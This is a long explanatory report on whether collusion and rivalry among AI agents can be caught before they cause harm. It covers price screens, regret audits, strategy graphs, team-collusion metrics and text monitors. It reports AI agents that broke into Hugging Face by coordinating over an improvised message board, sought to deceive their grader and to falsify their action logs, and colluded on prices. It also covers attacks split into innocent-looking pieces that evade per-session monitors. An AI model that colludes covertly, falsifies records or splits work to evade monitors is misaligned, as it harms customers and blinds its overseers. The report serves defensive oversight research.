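# Whether machine cartels and rivalries among AI agents can be detected before they cause harm

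## What machine cartels and rivalries are, and what it means to catch them in time

Companies now hand a growing share of routine work to AI agents. These are programs, usually running on a large language model, that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. They process documents, answer customers and write software, and simpler programs have set prices in some retail markets for years. When several agents trade in one market or work on the same computers, one agent's actions can change what the others do. They may collude against their customers, as the members of a price cartel do. They may also obstruct and damage one another's work. Either can happen without anyone instructing them to do it, and the people responsible may learn of it late or never.

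### Agents and the systems they form

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the model receives the result and plans the next one. A pricing agent in an online shop, for example, would read the day's sales and rivals' prices, set a new price, see what sells, and set another. A chatbot that answers a single question has no such loop, so it falls outside the definition.

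Other sources use different criteria for what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, requires, among other criteria, that a system can reliably make at least three tool calls (instructions by which the model operates other software) on its own and can accept a task without step-by-step directions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without its user, and places fully autonomous agents in the future. The degree of autonomy matters for detection because an agent that pauses for approval gives a person the chance to see each action, although reviewers who face many requests tend to approve them with little scrutiny.

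A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect one another's behaviour, whether through messages, a shared file or a public price list. Ten copies of one model count as ten agents because each works from its own record of events. Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools that assign sub-tasks to worker agents. More often, agents interacted by accident, for example when two employees' assistants edited the same calendar. Probably nobody had planned to monitor these interactions.

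An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An overseer is any person or body responsible for noticing and stopping harmful behaviour, such as the model's developer, the firm that deploys the agent, or a regulator. A bank that runs a customer-service agent is both principal and overseer, while a competition authority is only an overseer.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

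*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by whether cooperation is wanted and by how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to align their actions, as when two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road and one keeps left while the other keeps right. Conflict occurs between agents whose goals differ but overlap. The paper defines it as any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, typically in a market, where customers depend on sellers competing.

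Conflict in this sense is very broad and includes lawsuits and overfishing. Rivalry is the narrower case in which agents obstruct, disable or outbid one another in ways that harm their users or third parties. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example in which several agents are told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knows at the start that the others exist. The orders are not hostile, but they are incompatible, so no agent can finish without undoing another's work. Miscoordination can leave similar marks, since two agents that overwrite each other's files by mistake look much like deliberate rivals in the log.

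Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them or their goals at the expense of those they should serve or compete for. It is explicit if the agents reach it by communicating. For example, two shops each pay $10 for an item, and their pricing agents exchange messages and agree on a minimum price of $14. Collusion is tacit if the agents reach it only by observing and responding to each other's actions. One agent might raise its price by a dollar, the other follows instead of undercutting it, and the first raises its price again. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions under which human firms sustain collusion, including a small group that meets repeatedly, a clear view of each other's moves, high barriers to newcomers and a credible way to punish a member who cheats. A few pricing agents that read the same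 listings all day would meet at least some of these conditions.

The line between explicit and tacit collusion is less clear for machines than for people. Agents can hide signals in the wording of ordinary text or in the size and timing of bids, which researchers call steganography. This collusion is explicit because the agents are communicating, but it may look tacit to an overseer. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' choices can also line up because of a common cause, without any communication between them. The word "collude" here describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and does not imply a guilty mind.

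Collusion can also arise inside a team whose members should all pursue one goal. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, give a definition for this case that an auditor can compute. Let F be the score that the team should maximise, x\* the joint choice that it reaches in normal operation, and S a coalition of at least two agents. For some amount Δ greater than zero, the coalition is Δ-collusive if

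F(x\*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ

where x_S stands for the coalition's actual choices and x_rest for everyone else's, held at a baseline. In words, the coalition's choices cost the team at least Δ. Suppose that the agents that plan shifts in a hospital normally produce a plan worth 100 points, and that two of them arrange the easy cases for themselves and bring it down to 88. They are then collusive for any Δ up to 12. The formula needs no evidence of intent or secrecy, which is its attraction. But two merely clumsy agents could lose the same 12 points, and so it has to go together with a condition that Nakamura and colleagues state in words: the coalition must coordinate to steer the outcome away from the team's goal.

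### Why coordination alone is no offence

Most principals want their agents to cooperate. Coding agents that divide up a job are doing what their users asked for, and a purchasing agent that never reached a deal with a selling agent would be useless. Even between competitors, a firm that sees a rival's public price and independently decides to match it generally breaks no law, and if it lowers its price to do so, its customers benefit. So an overseer who has shown that several agents coordinate has not yet shown wrongdoing. The overseer still has to ask whom the coordination harms and which rule or duty it breaches.

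These two questions can have different answers. Reid and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as a strategy that the agreement governing the shared market prohibits. Hammond and colleagues start from the harm, and they observe that some AI collusion may be lawful because existing legislation may not cover it. Under a harm-based definition like the one above, an overseer can recognise collusion but have no legal case against it.

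Idowu and colleagues call the task of separating useful cooperation from collusion the boundary problem, and *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists methods for it among its three research priorities. Penalizing all coordination would not solve the problem, because it would also deter legitimate cooperation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) also describes a trade-off in how developers train agents. Agents that defer readily to a group are more likely to collude on a large scale, while those that stick firmly to their own task may take extreme action against whatever stands in the way.

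Most failures of a multi-agent system hurt the organisation that deployed it, but price collusion usually benefits that organisation at its customers' expense. The organisation therefore has little incentive to read its logs closely for signs of collusion. By contrast, a user whose work another agent has destroyed can be expected to complain.

### The timeline

Whether detection comes in time depends on the order of five moments. The table defines each one and dates it in two invented cases, a price cartel and an intrusion in which agents collect passwords to break into a company's systems and wipe a database.

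| Moment | What happens | Price cartel | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The collusive or hostile behaviour begins | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| First recorded trace | A log, message or price record captures a sign of it | Day 0 | Day 1 |
| Recognition | An overseer understands what is happening | Day 20 | Day 3 |
| Effective response | A measure stops the behaviour | Day 30 | Day 5 |
| First serious harm | Someone suffers the loss that oversight should prevent | Day 0 | Day 6, if nothing stops it |

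The detection delay, from onset to recognition, is 20 days for the cartel and 3 for the intrusion. The response delay, from recognition to the measure that stops the behaviour, is 10 days for the cartel and 2 for the intrusion. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the first serious harm. If the log entry of day 1 was clear enough to act on, the lead time for the intrusion was 5 days. The overseer took 2 days to understand the entry and 2 more to respond, which left one day before the harm. If locking the accounts had required the consent of a board that meets once a week, the same warning might have come too late to prevent the harm.

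Detection is in time only if an effective response comes before serious harm. Recognizing a usable warning and then responding effectively must together take less than the lead time, which runs from the warning to the harm.

A trace and a recognition are easy to confuse in hindsight. The marketplace in the example records every price, so evidence of the cartel exists from day 0, and an investigator can find it afterwards. That evidence is a usable warning only if it is clear enough for an overseer to act on with what is known at the time. A trace may even exist before onset, if the agents write down their plan first.

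The response delay deserves as much attention as the detection delay, and is partly a choice. Idowu and colleagues propose a graduated response in which a weak signal leads to closer scrutiny, a stronger one to an audit and restricted communication, and a still stronger one to sanctions. These steps protect honest agents from false alarms, meaning alerts raised when there is no collusion or rivalry, but each takes time. A circuit breaker, which halts activity automatically once some threshold is crossed, responds almost at once, but a false alarm then stops legitimate business. Agents act at machine speed, while organisations settle disputes at human or legal speed, so a procedure that would be prompt for human offenders may be slow for agents.

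### Harm that accumulates and harm that comes later

In the cartel column of the table, the first serious harm falls on the day of onset because an overcharge begins when prices go up, or soon after, and grows for as long as they stay up. Suppose customers together overpay by $100,000 a day. The overcharge comes to $3 million if an overseer stops the cartel after 30 days, and $73 million if it runs for two years. Stopping it at 30 days spares customers $70 million but not the first $3 million. A court may order repayment later, but that would compensate customers for the harm rather than prevent it. Only a test before deployment could have prevented the whole overcharge, by revealing the agents' tendency to collude so that the firm kept them out of the market.

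A day of delay costs the same whether it is spent recognising the cartel or responding to it. Cutting the response from 10 days to 1 would save $900,000, as would recognising the cartel nine days sooner. An overseer might reasonably decide that small overcharges are not serious and set the threshold at, say, $1 million. The cartel reaches that sum on day 10, so detection is in time if recognition and response together take less than ten days. But that threshold is the overseer's choice rather than a fact about the cartel. Prices may also climb gradually. If the overcharge rises evenly from zero to $100,000 a day over the first month, that month costs about $1.5 million instead of $3 million, and the sign in the prices is faintest early on, when stopping the cartel would save the most.

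In an intrusion, by contrast, the main damage comes at the end, after the agents have found a weakness, gained access and prepared. A warning can come before the damage, and a response during the build-up can prevent it entirely, but a response an hour after the database is gone prevents none of that loss.

A monitor (a person, program or model that watches agents and raises alerts) can therefore be good against one kind of harm and poor against the other. Suppose one monitor always recognises trouble on day 10, while another does so on day 1 half the time and on day 19 the other half. Both take 10 days on average, so the expected overcharge from the cartel is $1 million with either, leaving the response delay aside. Against an intrusion with a six-day build-up, the first monitor is always too late, while the second is in time in half the cases. The average delay matters for accumulating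 harm, but preventing delayed harm depends on the chance that the detection and response delays together fit inside the build-up.

Cartels mostly cause harm that accumulates, and rivalries often cause harm that is delayed, but there are exceptions. Agents that block each other's work start wasting money immediately. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 were cooperating with one another, as Anderson stresses.

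### Five views, and what divides them

Researchers and regulators disagree about where an overseer should look for coordination among AI agents, and about whether monitoring is enough. Some think a screen, a statistical test on prices, bids or other market data, can detect coordination from the agents' actions. Others would rely on the agents' messages and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A third group would examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe (a small classifier trained on those numbers) may find signs of collusion that do not appear in the text. Sceptics argue that none of these methods can distinguish some kinds of coordination from innocent behaviour. Others conclude from this that the main safeguard must be prevention, through the design of markets and agents and through testing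 before deployment.

The views can be partly combined. Nakamura and colleagues find that neither conversations nor actions are sufficient alone, and Reid and colleagues list monitoring of actions, messages and internal activity side by side. Four facts affect how much weight each view deserves.

- How fast can a monitor be without too many false alarms? Any monitor is fast if it may raise an alert at everything, and the case for detection needs one that is quick and seldom wrong.
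- How long does price collusion go unnoticed? If the usual answer is years, screens do little for customers in practice, however well they perform on old data.
- How do rivalries come to light? A monitor that catches them during the build-up is worth far more than a user who finds the damage.
- Do overseers act on early warnings? Where they do not, a better detector shortens the detection delay and leaves the harm as it was.

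## The view that prices and actions reveal collusion

A cartel makes money only if its members charge more than they would in competition. They can hide their messages and motives, but customers must see the price to pay it. Economists who look for cartels have therefore long worked from market data, and several research groups now do the same with pricing algorithms.

Algorithms may have no motive to discover. The survey *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes simulations in which simple programs learned to keep prices high although nobody had programmed them to. Someone who read their source code would have found no intent to collude. Language models write down reasons, but these are an unreliable guide. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models as pricing agents, and the one whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions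 still kept prices above the competitive level. Evidence from actions does not depend on the agent's inner workings, so an auditor can treat a ten-line pricing rule and a large language model in the same way.

### Screens for human cartels

The oldest screens use simple features of a price series. Unusually steady prices are one warning sign, because members of a cartel have to agree on every change, which is slow and risky, so they often leave prices alone while their costs move. Another is a structural break, a date on which the relation between price and cost changes abruptly for no visible reason. If the price of bread follows the price of flour for six years and then stays the same while flour becomes a third cheaper, an investigator would want to know what the bakers did when the pattern changed. In auctions for public contracts, investigators look for firms that take turns winning,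 or for losing bids that are too high to be serious.

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. Long contracts keep prices steady, and a builder with a full order book may bid high because it does not want the job. Authorities can use a screen to decide where to look, but it seldom proves anything alone. Screens also work best with data from before the cartel began, and there is no such data if the agents have colluded since their first week in a market.

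In 2022, Chassang and colleagues proposed a test for procurement auctions that checks whether a firm's bids make sense for a firm pursuing its own profit, rather than looking for odd patterns. If the firm could have earned more by shifting all its bids by some percentage, it was probably not competing. The test requires the bids of every firm in the auction. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) discusses it as related to its own test.

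### The regret test

Hartline and colleagues apply this idea to one seller at a time. They measure its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by consistently choosing differently, given what the others did. A competitive seller picks the best price it can find against whatever its rivals charge, so it has little regret. A cartel lasts only while its members don't undercut one another, so each member charges more than its own best price. Its regret is the profit it gives up by doing so.

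*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) simulated a market with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2 per unit, on a price scale from 0 to 1. In competition, they charge about 0.50 and 0.55. The simulated sellers were programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn, and they usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. Collusion at these prices raises the first seller's profit from 0.1595 to 0.1694 a round. But with its rival at 0.65, the first seller would have earned 0.1755 by charging 0.50, so it has a regret of about 0.006 a round.

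The auditor does not know the demand in the market and has to estimate it. The test has five steps.

1. The seller hands over a record of every round, with the price it posted, the quantity it sold, and the probabilities with which its program chose among the possible prices. The auditor needs neither the source code nor the rivals' prices.
2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices, by weighting each sale by the rarity of its price. If the program posts 0.50 in one round out of 20, a sale at 0.50 counts twentyfold, and the other 19 rounds count as zero for that price. The figure for any single round is far off, but the average over many rounds is right.
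3. For each price that the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most, for example 0.50 in every round in which the seller charged 0.60. The sum of these gains, averaged over all rounds, is the estimated regret.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every production cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.
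5. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level r.

In symbols, the regret over T rounds is

R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)], with u_t(p) = (p − c) · x_t(p)

where p_t is the price in round t, c the cost, x_t(p) the quantity that the seller would sell at price p in that round, and σ a rule that replaces each price with another.

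Because σ may replace each price differently, economists call this quantity swap regret or calibrated regret. A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with that of the best single price, but some colluders have no regret of that kind. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn more than this pair, so the seller has no regret by the simpler measure. Replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60 would have earned more, and swap regret includes that gain. The simpler measure can also fail to detect collusion when sellers have no private knowledge about buyers. Hartline and colleagues prove that in some markets a seller can lead a common type of learning program into high prices for a constant share of all rounds, while the simpler regret of both sellers shrinks to zero.

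Demanding low swap regret from every seller is arguably fair because it is easy to achieve. Computer scientists have known since the 2000s how to write programs whose swap regret shrinks towards zero whatever rivals do, so a seller can comply without anyone's cooperation. If all sellers comply, prices approach an equilibrium in which no seller could gain by deviating. The test also doesn't penalise sellers just because their prices move together. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher then, but each is still choosing its best price.

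A seller passes if its record is consistent with competition for at least one plausible cost. It fails if its regret was too high at every plausible cost, or if it tried too few prices for anyone to tell. Neither result establishes whether there is a cartel. An incompetent seller also has high regret, and Hartline concedes that a seller who posts a high price to draw others upwards looks exactly like one who posts it out of ignorance. He proposes defining competitive behaviour and requiring it, without defining collusion. In American antitrust terms this would be a per se rule, which prohibits a practice without inquiring into its effects. It would go beyond present American law, under which tacit collusion is not in itself illegal.

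Giving sellers the benefit of the doubt about their costs creates a loophole. In the small market above, a price of 0.60 is a poor response to 0.65 for a seller with a cost of 0.1, but it would be the best response for a seller with a cost of 0.3. Over full simulated runs, in which the programs also tried other prices, Hartline and colleagues estimated a regret of about 0.012 at the true cost and only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the same seller fails if the auditor knows its costs well and passes if the plausible range extends to 0.3. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that vendors of pricing software log the costs their customers enter. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a scheme that leaves the level of prices competitive and that regret audits miss even when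 costs are known.

### How many rounds the test needs

Hartline's survey gives a number of rounds that is always sufficient:

n = O( (k·p / (α·r))² · log(k/δ) )

Here n is the number of rounds, k the number of price levels, p the highest price, α the smallest probability with which the program tries any price, r the target regret, and δ the chance of a wrong verdict. The O stands for a constant factor. Given this many rounds, a seller with regret of at most r passes, and one with regret above 2r fails, each with probability 1 − δ.

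With ten price levels, a highest price of 1, α = 0.05 and r = 0.1, k·p/(α·r) is 10/0.005, or 2,000. Its square is 4 million rounds, before the constant and the logarithm. Halving r to 0.05 doubles the fraction and so quadruples the rounds to 16 million. With the constant given in the 2024 paper by Hartline and colleagues, and a 5 per cent chance of error, the 4 million becomes about 73 million.

Whether such a number is practical depends on how often the seller sets a price.

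| Target regret r | Rounds, before constant and logarithm | At one price a second | At one price a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 million | 46 days | 11,000 years |
| 0.05 | 16 million | 185 days | 44,000 years |
| 0.006 | 1.1 billion | 35 years | 3 million years |

The last row is there because a target of 0.1 is very lenient. The first seller in the small market earns about 0.17 a round, so a regret of 0.1 would be more than half its profit. The simulated colluders had an estimated regret of 0.012, so the auditor would have to set r at about 0.006 to be sure of failing them.

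The value of α is also optimistic. A program that tries each of ten prices at least 5 per cent of the time has to choose its price at random in half of all rounds, and few shops would accept that. If it experiments in one round out of 20 instead, α falls to 0.005 and the number of rounds needed rises from 4 million to 400 million, or almost 13 years at one price a second. The 2025 version of the test no longer requires the seller to try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did try, or, if it tried no lower price, that every buyer would have bought. A seller therefore cannot pass by never trying low prices.

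These figures come from a guarantee that holds for every possible pattern of demand, including one that changes in the most misleading way, so an ordinary market should require far less data. The simulated runs above lasted a million rounds, and the estimates from them already showed the difference between the true and the assumed cost, even though the programs experimented so rarely that the formula would have required tens of trillions of rounds. Without the guarantee, however, the auditor does not know how often such an estimate is wrong. How much faster the test could be if the auditor tolerated more false alarms is a separate question. Hartline and colleagues recommend the test mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

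The test is also poorly suited to catching a cartel early, because it averages regret over the whole record and a cartel that forms late barely affects the result at first. If a seller competes for 900 days and then colludes for 100 with a regret of 0.012, its average over the 1,000 days is 0.0012. An auditor could use a shorter window, but would then have fewer rounds to work with. The test is currently better suited to periodic inspections than to early warning, and Hartline and colleagues leave open whether it can run continuously, without a length that the regulator fixes in advance.

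### Strategy graphs

A price record, however long, does not show what sellers would have done if one of them had cut its price. That matters because a lasting cartel normally needs a way to punish members who undercut the others, while sellers can also drift into high prices by mistake. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of trading agents built on language models, relies on deviation tests for its conclusions about punishment and warns that outcomes alone are not enough to establish collusion or rule it out.

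In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose a way to examine all possible reactions at once. They assume an authority can query each firm's pricing policy with learning switched off. The authority does not need to see the code, the training data or any market prices.

In their simplest market, two firms choose among a low, a middle and a high price. The low price is the competitive one and the high price is what a monopolist would charge. Each firm remembers only the last round, so there are nine possible pairs of last prices. For each pair, the auditor checks which prices the two policies would set next and draws an arrow from the old pair to the new one. From any starting pair, the arrows eventually lead to an attractor, which is either a pair that leads back to itself or a loop of several pairs.

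If the firms compete, all nine arrows lead to the pair low-low, including the arrow from low-low itself. In a typical collusive graph, high-high leads to itself, low-low leads to high-high, and the other seven pairs lead to low-low. If one firm undercuts its rival, both therefore charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price.

Two numbers distinguish the graphs. To find the maximum betweenness, the auditor takes each pair outside the attractor, counts how many starting points have a path to the attractor through that pair (including the pair itself), and keeps the largest count. This is 1 in the competitive graph and 8 in the collusive one, because every path in the collusive graph runs through low-low, the punishment. The attractor in-degree is the number of arrows that lead directly into the attractor, which is 9 under competition and 2 under collusion. The auditor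 can calculate both numbers without knowing which prices are high.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn compared these numbers with a collusion index based on profits, which is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. Over the 101 equilibria of the three-price market, the index had a correlation of 0.94 with maximum betweenness and −0.83 with attractor in-degree. They then trained pairs of Q-learning programs in 1,800 runs of a market with 15 prices, and therefore 225 situations. The correlations were 0.67 and −0.67, but varied with how much weight the programs gave to future profits. Programs that gave them very little weight seldom colluded, and the graph measures were uninformative for those programs. The correlation with betweenness rose to 0.73 for the programs that gave future profits the most weight. Among the most collusive runs in that group, the median betweenness was 223 out of a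 possible 224, so nearly every path back to the usual prices went through a single punishment.

A correlation of 0.67 is substantial, but betweenness still accounts for less than half of the variation in the index. There is also no threshold above which a graph counts as collusive, and a bottleneck may come from an arbitrary response to a situation that rarely arose in training. The measures also miss some collusive strategies. Of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn class as competitive, 27 contain a high price that the firms would keep until the first price cut and then abandon permanently. Because nothing leads back to the high price, it sits in a separate part of the graph, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn compute their measures only on the largest part. Their learned policies rarely had this form.

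The number of queries also grows quickly. Three firms with 15 prices and a memory of two rounds have more than 11 million possible situations. A language model that reads news and sales reports before it sets a price has no finite list of situations, and it may give different answers to the same question. For now the method suits simple pricing programs, and it is proposed as a screen to use alongside price data. Its great advantage is speed, because the auditor queries the policies instead of waiting for rounds in the market. The audit can therefore take place on or before the day a policy goes into use.

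### Testing agents before deployment

A test that detects collusion before a pricing agent sets a real price prevents the entire overcharge that would otherwise build up before detection. The standard objection is that testers can only try the agent against opponents and in markets they have thought of.

There is good evidence for the objection. Eschenbaum and Meylahn took policies from 500 runs in which pairs of programs had trained together and mostly colluded, with an average collusion index of 0.65. When they paired each policy with one from another run, the average fell to 0.14. A tester who used only pairings across runs would have approved most of these policies, even though they would have colluded as soon as they were paired with their original partners again. Testing them only with their original partners would have led the tester to reject policies that do little harm when paired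 with others.

Researchers disagree about which partners are realistic. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) criticise existing evaluations for relying on long learning periods, on assumptions about how readily the other side will adopt collusive strategies, and on sellers with identical settings. They model agents that arrive with finished policies, some competitive, some naively cooperative and some robustly collusive. This is probably closer to how a firm would use an agent it has bought.

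Hartline and colleagues add that a pricing program in a live market receives too many combinations of inputs for anyone to test more than a small fraction. The program may also behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's software did during emissions checks. Testing every seller's program on the same fixed, public set of cases would treat firms equally but would also let them prepare for those cases.

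These limits weaken the evidence from a passed test much more than from a failed one. If an agent colludes with a copy of itself in a realistic test, its developer learns of the problem before any customer buys the agent. Tests with copies are especially important because competing firms may well buy the same software. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, some of the small trained models learned to respond to price cuts, which can sustain collusion between their copies. A sensible programme would therefore include copies, unfamiliar agents and rivals that deliberately undercut, and the developer would repeat it after every update. Audits of market data would still be necessary for cases that the tests miss, but they would detect collusion only after a delay.

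### Collusion inside a team

In a team of agents that share out work there are no prices to examine, but an auditor can still calculate regret if the team's goal takes the form of a score. Nakamura and colleagues do this in *COLOSSEUM*. The definition quoted earlier, in which a coalition costs the team at least Δ, measures the damage. To describe what the coalition is after, they suppose that each member acts as if it were maximising

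(1 − λ)·F_n + λ·F_c

where F_n is the team's score, F_c is the coalition's hidden objective, and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent is loyal to the team, and at λ = 1 it cares only about the coalition. No agent computes this sum. The auditor uses λ to describe how strongly the hidden objective seems to influence behaviour, and distinguishes the λ that an agent's instructions imply from the λ that its conduct suggests. When the instructions imply zero and the conduct suggests more, Nakamura and colleagues call the collusion unprompted.

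They also measure who gains. For each agent, the auditor holds everyone else's choices fixed and calculates the agent's shortfall, which is how much more reward it could have earned with its best choice. The coalition advantage is the average shortfall among outsiders minus the average among members. If each member falls short by 2 points and each outsider by 6, the advantage is 4. This helps distinguish colluders from agents that are merely clumsy, since there is no reason for clumsy agents to regularly do better than the others.

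In the main experiment, which used 19 language models, Nakamura and colleagues compared teams in which two agents had a private channel with teams that had only a public one. The agents first discussed their plans and then chose their actions, in tasks such as assigning software jobs or arranging patient transfers between hospitals. A separate model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

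When the two agents had ordinary instructions, the coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, while the conversation score rose by a point or more in only 2. When the instructions told them to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models. The 11 models are weak evidence, because random variation would raise the advantage in about half the models even if the private channel made no difference. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so any gain may come partly from better planning rather than secrecy. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise in 15 models, but those agents had been told to maximise their joint reward.

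There was no sign that the models whose conversations sounded most collusive gained the most. Across the 19 models, the conversation score and the coalition advantage had a slightly negative correlation, −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with collusive ones, but with so few models neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude in text and then often choose innocent actions.

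Some of these plans fail for practical reasons. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often had too few options to carry out their plans. In the software task, colluders who claimed authority over the others or offered them favours sometimes both went for the same attractive job, and had more than twice the regret they had without such tactics. An overseer looking only at the outcome would have seen two agents doing badly. The same agents might have succeeded with wider permissions, so a failed attempt is a warning, but evidence from actions can miss it.

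Actions also do not show who belongs to the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues knew who the members were because they had set up the private channel themselves, and the coalition advantage cannot be calculated without that information. A team of 20 agents has 190 possible pairs, and some will do better than the rest by chance. An overseer who does not know which agents to suspect would have to check every pair or find other evidence of who is working together, most obviously in the agents' messages.

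## The view that messages and written reasoning reveal it

Agents usually have to communicate to coordinate, and many language models write out a chain of thought before they act. These messages and written reasoning may appear before any harm occurs. A regret test needs prices from many rounds of a cartel, whereas a message proposing a minimum price of $14 is evidence as soon as an agent sends it. Proponents of monitoring text therefore expect it to give earlier warning than monitoring outcomes.

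Text can also settle questions that actions leave open, such as who belongs to a coalition or whether an agent overwrote another's file on purpose.

### Plans that appeared in writing

The best evidence for this view comes from AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but communicated through an improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some of their messages and reasoning. On 12 May, 60 days before the break-in, an agent in an earlier training run lacked a file, reasoned that it "Could communicate by uploading note", and left a note asking other agents for the file. In July, one agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared to copy a dataset out of Hugging Face's systems. Another noted in its reasoning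 that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against its goal.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the incident. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. The agents were often very explicit about wanting to deceive the program they believed would score their work. They looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the agents had not learned to worry about who reads them.

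### How a text monitor works

A text monitor uses a log of each agent's messages, its commands to other software, the results it received and, if the developer provides it, its chain of thought. A second language model reads part of the log, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 10. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system alerts a person or blocks the agent's next step. Engineers can set the threshold by scoring the logs of honest agents and choosing a level that only one in a hundred exceeds.

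OpenAI's current monitors look for signs of deception, data theft and sabotage, among other things. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Recognition and response would then take about an hour after a monitor detects something.

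The simplest monitors score each agent alone. To judge a group, a monitor has to combine what it knows about the members. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a study of agents that vote on a joint decision, writes this as

R_t = f(s_·,1, …, s_·,t)

where s_·,t stands for the scores of all agents in round t, and R_t is the risk value for the whole group after that round. Much depends on the rule f. Suppose that five agents each score 3 out of 10 and that the threshold for a single agent is 8. If f picks the highest score, the group's risk is 3 and there is no alert. If f adds the scores, the risk is 15, which would exceed a group threshold of 12. But five honest agents with an unusual task might also reach 15, so engineers would have to set the group threshold from the logs of honest groups.

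The study also distinguishes monitors that give a verdict before the vote from those that give one after it. A later verdict can draw on more text, but an alert at that point can no longer prevent the decision. A high detection rate after the vote is therefore little evidence of how early a monitor can raise an alert.

### Harm in innocent pieces

Adding up individual agents' suspicion scores does not help if every agent's text looks innocent. Suppose that the bidding agents of three construction firms post on the same trade forum. One mentions that its crews are busy in March, another that its crews are busy in April, and the third asks when bidding closes for the May contracts. Each remark is routine, but read together and alongside the firms' bids, they could be a timetable for taking turns winning contracts. Monitoring one agent's log cannot reveal this, because the evidence is in the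 combination of remarks. Three busy firms could also produce the same remarks, so even monitoring all three logs would provide grounds for suspicion rather than proof.

Anderson points out that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. Each agent may be easy to monitor while the group is not. In 2025, human attackers used Anthropic's model Claude against thirty targets, dividing the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign later by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

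*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a monitor misses when it checks one session at a time. The researchers built a system in which a supervising model divides a hacking exercise among worker agents and presents each piece as ordinary engineering. A monitor that caught nearly all attacks split into steps within one conversation caught only about a fifth of those spread across several agents. The distributed attackers could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor caught them.

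Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that links sessions. A standard monitor scores each request, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a second model reads them together and judges whether they belong to one campaign. The second model also reads any single request whose score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. Few requests reach the second model, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99 per cent of traffic.

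| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked sessions | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked sessions | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The linked monitor also caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier. This moderate improvement shrinks as ordinary traffic grows. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations, the monitor in the last row would wrongly refuse about 400 benign ones and still miss a third of the campaigns.

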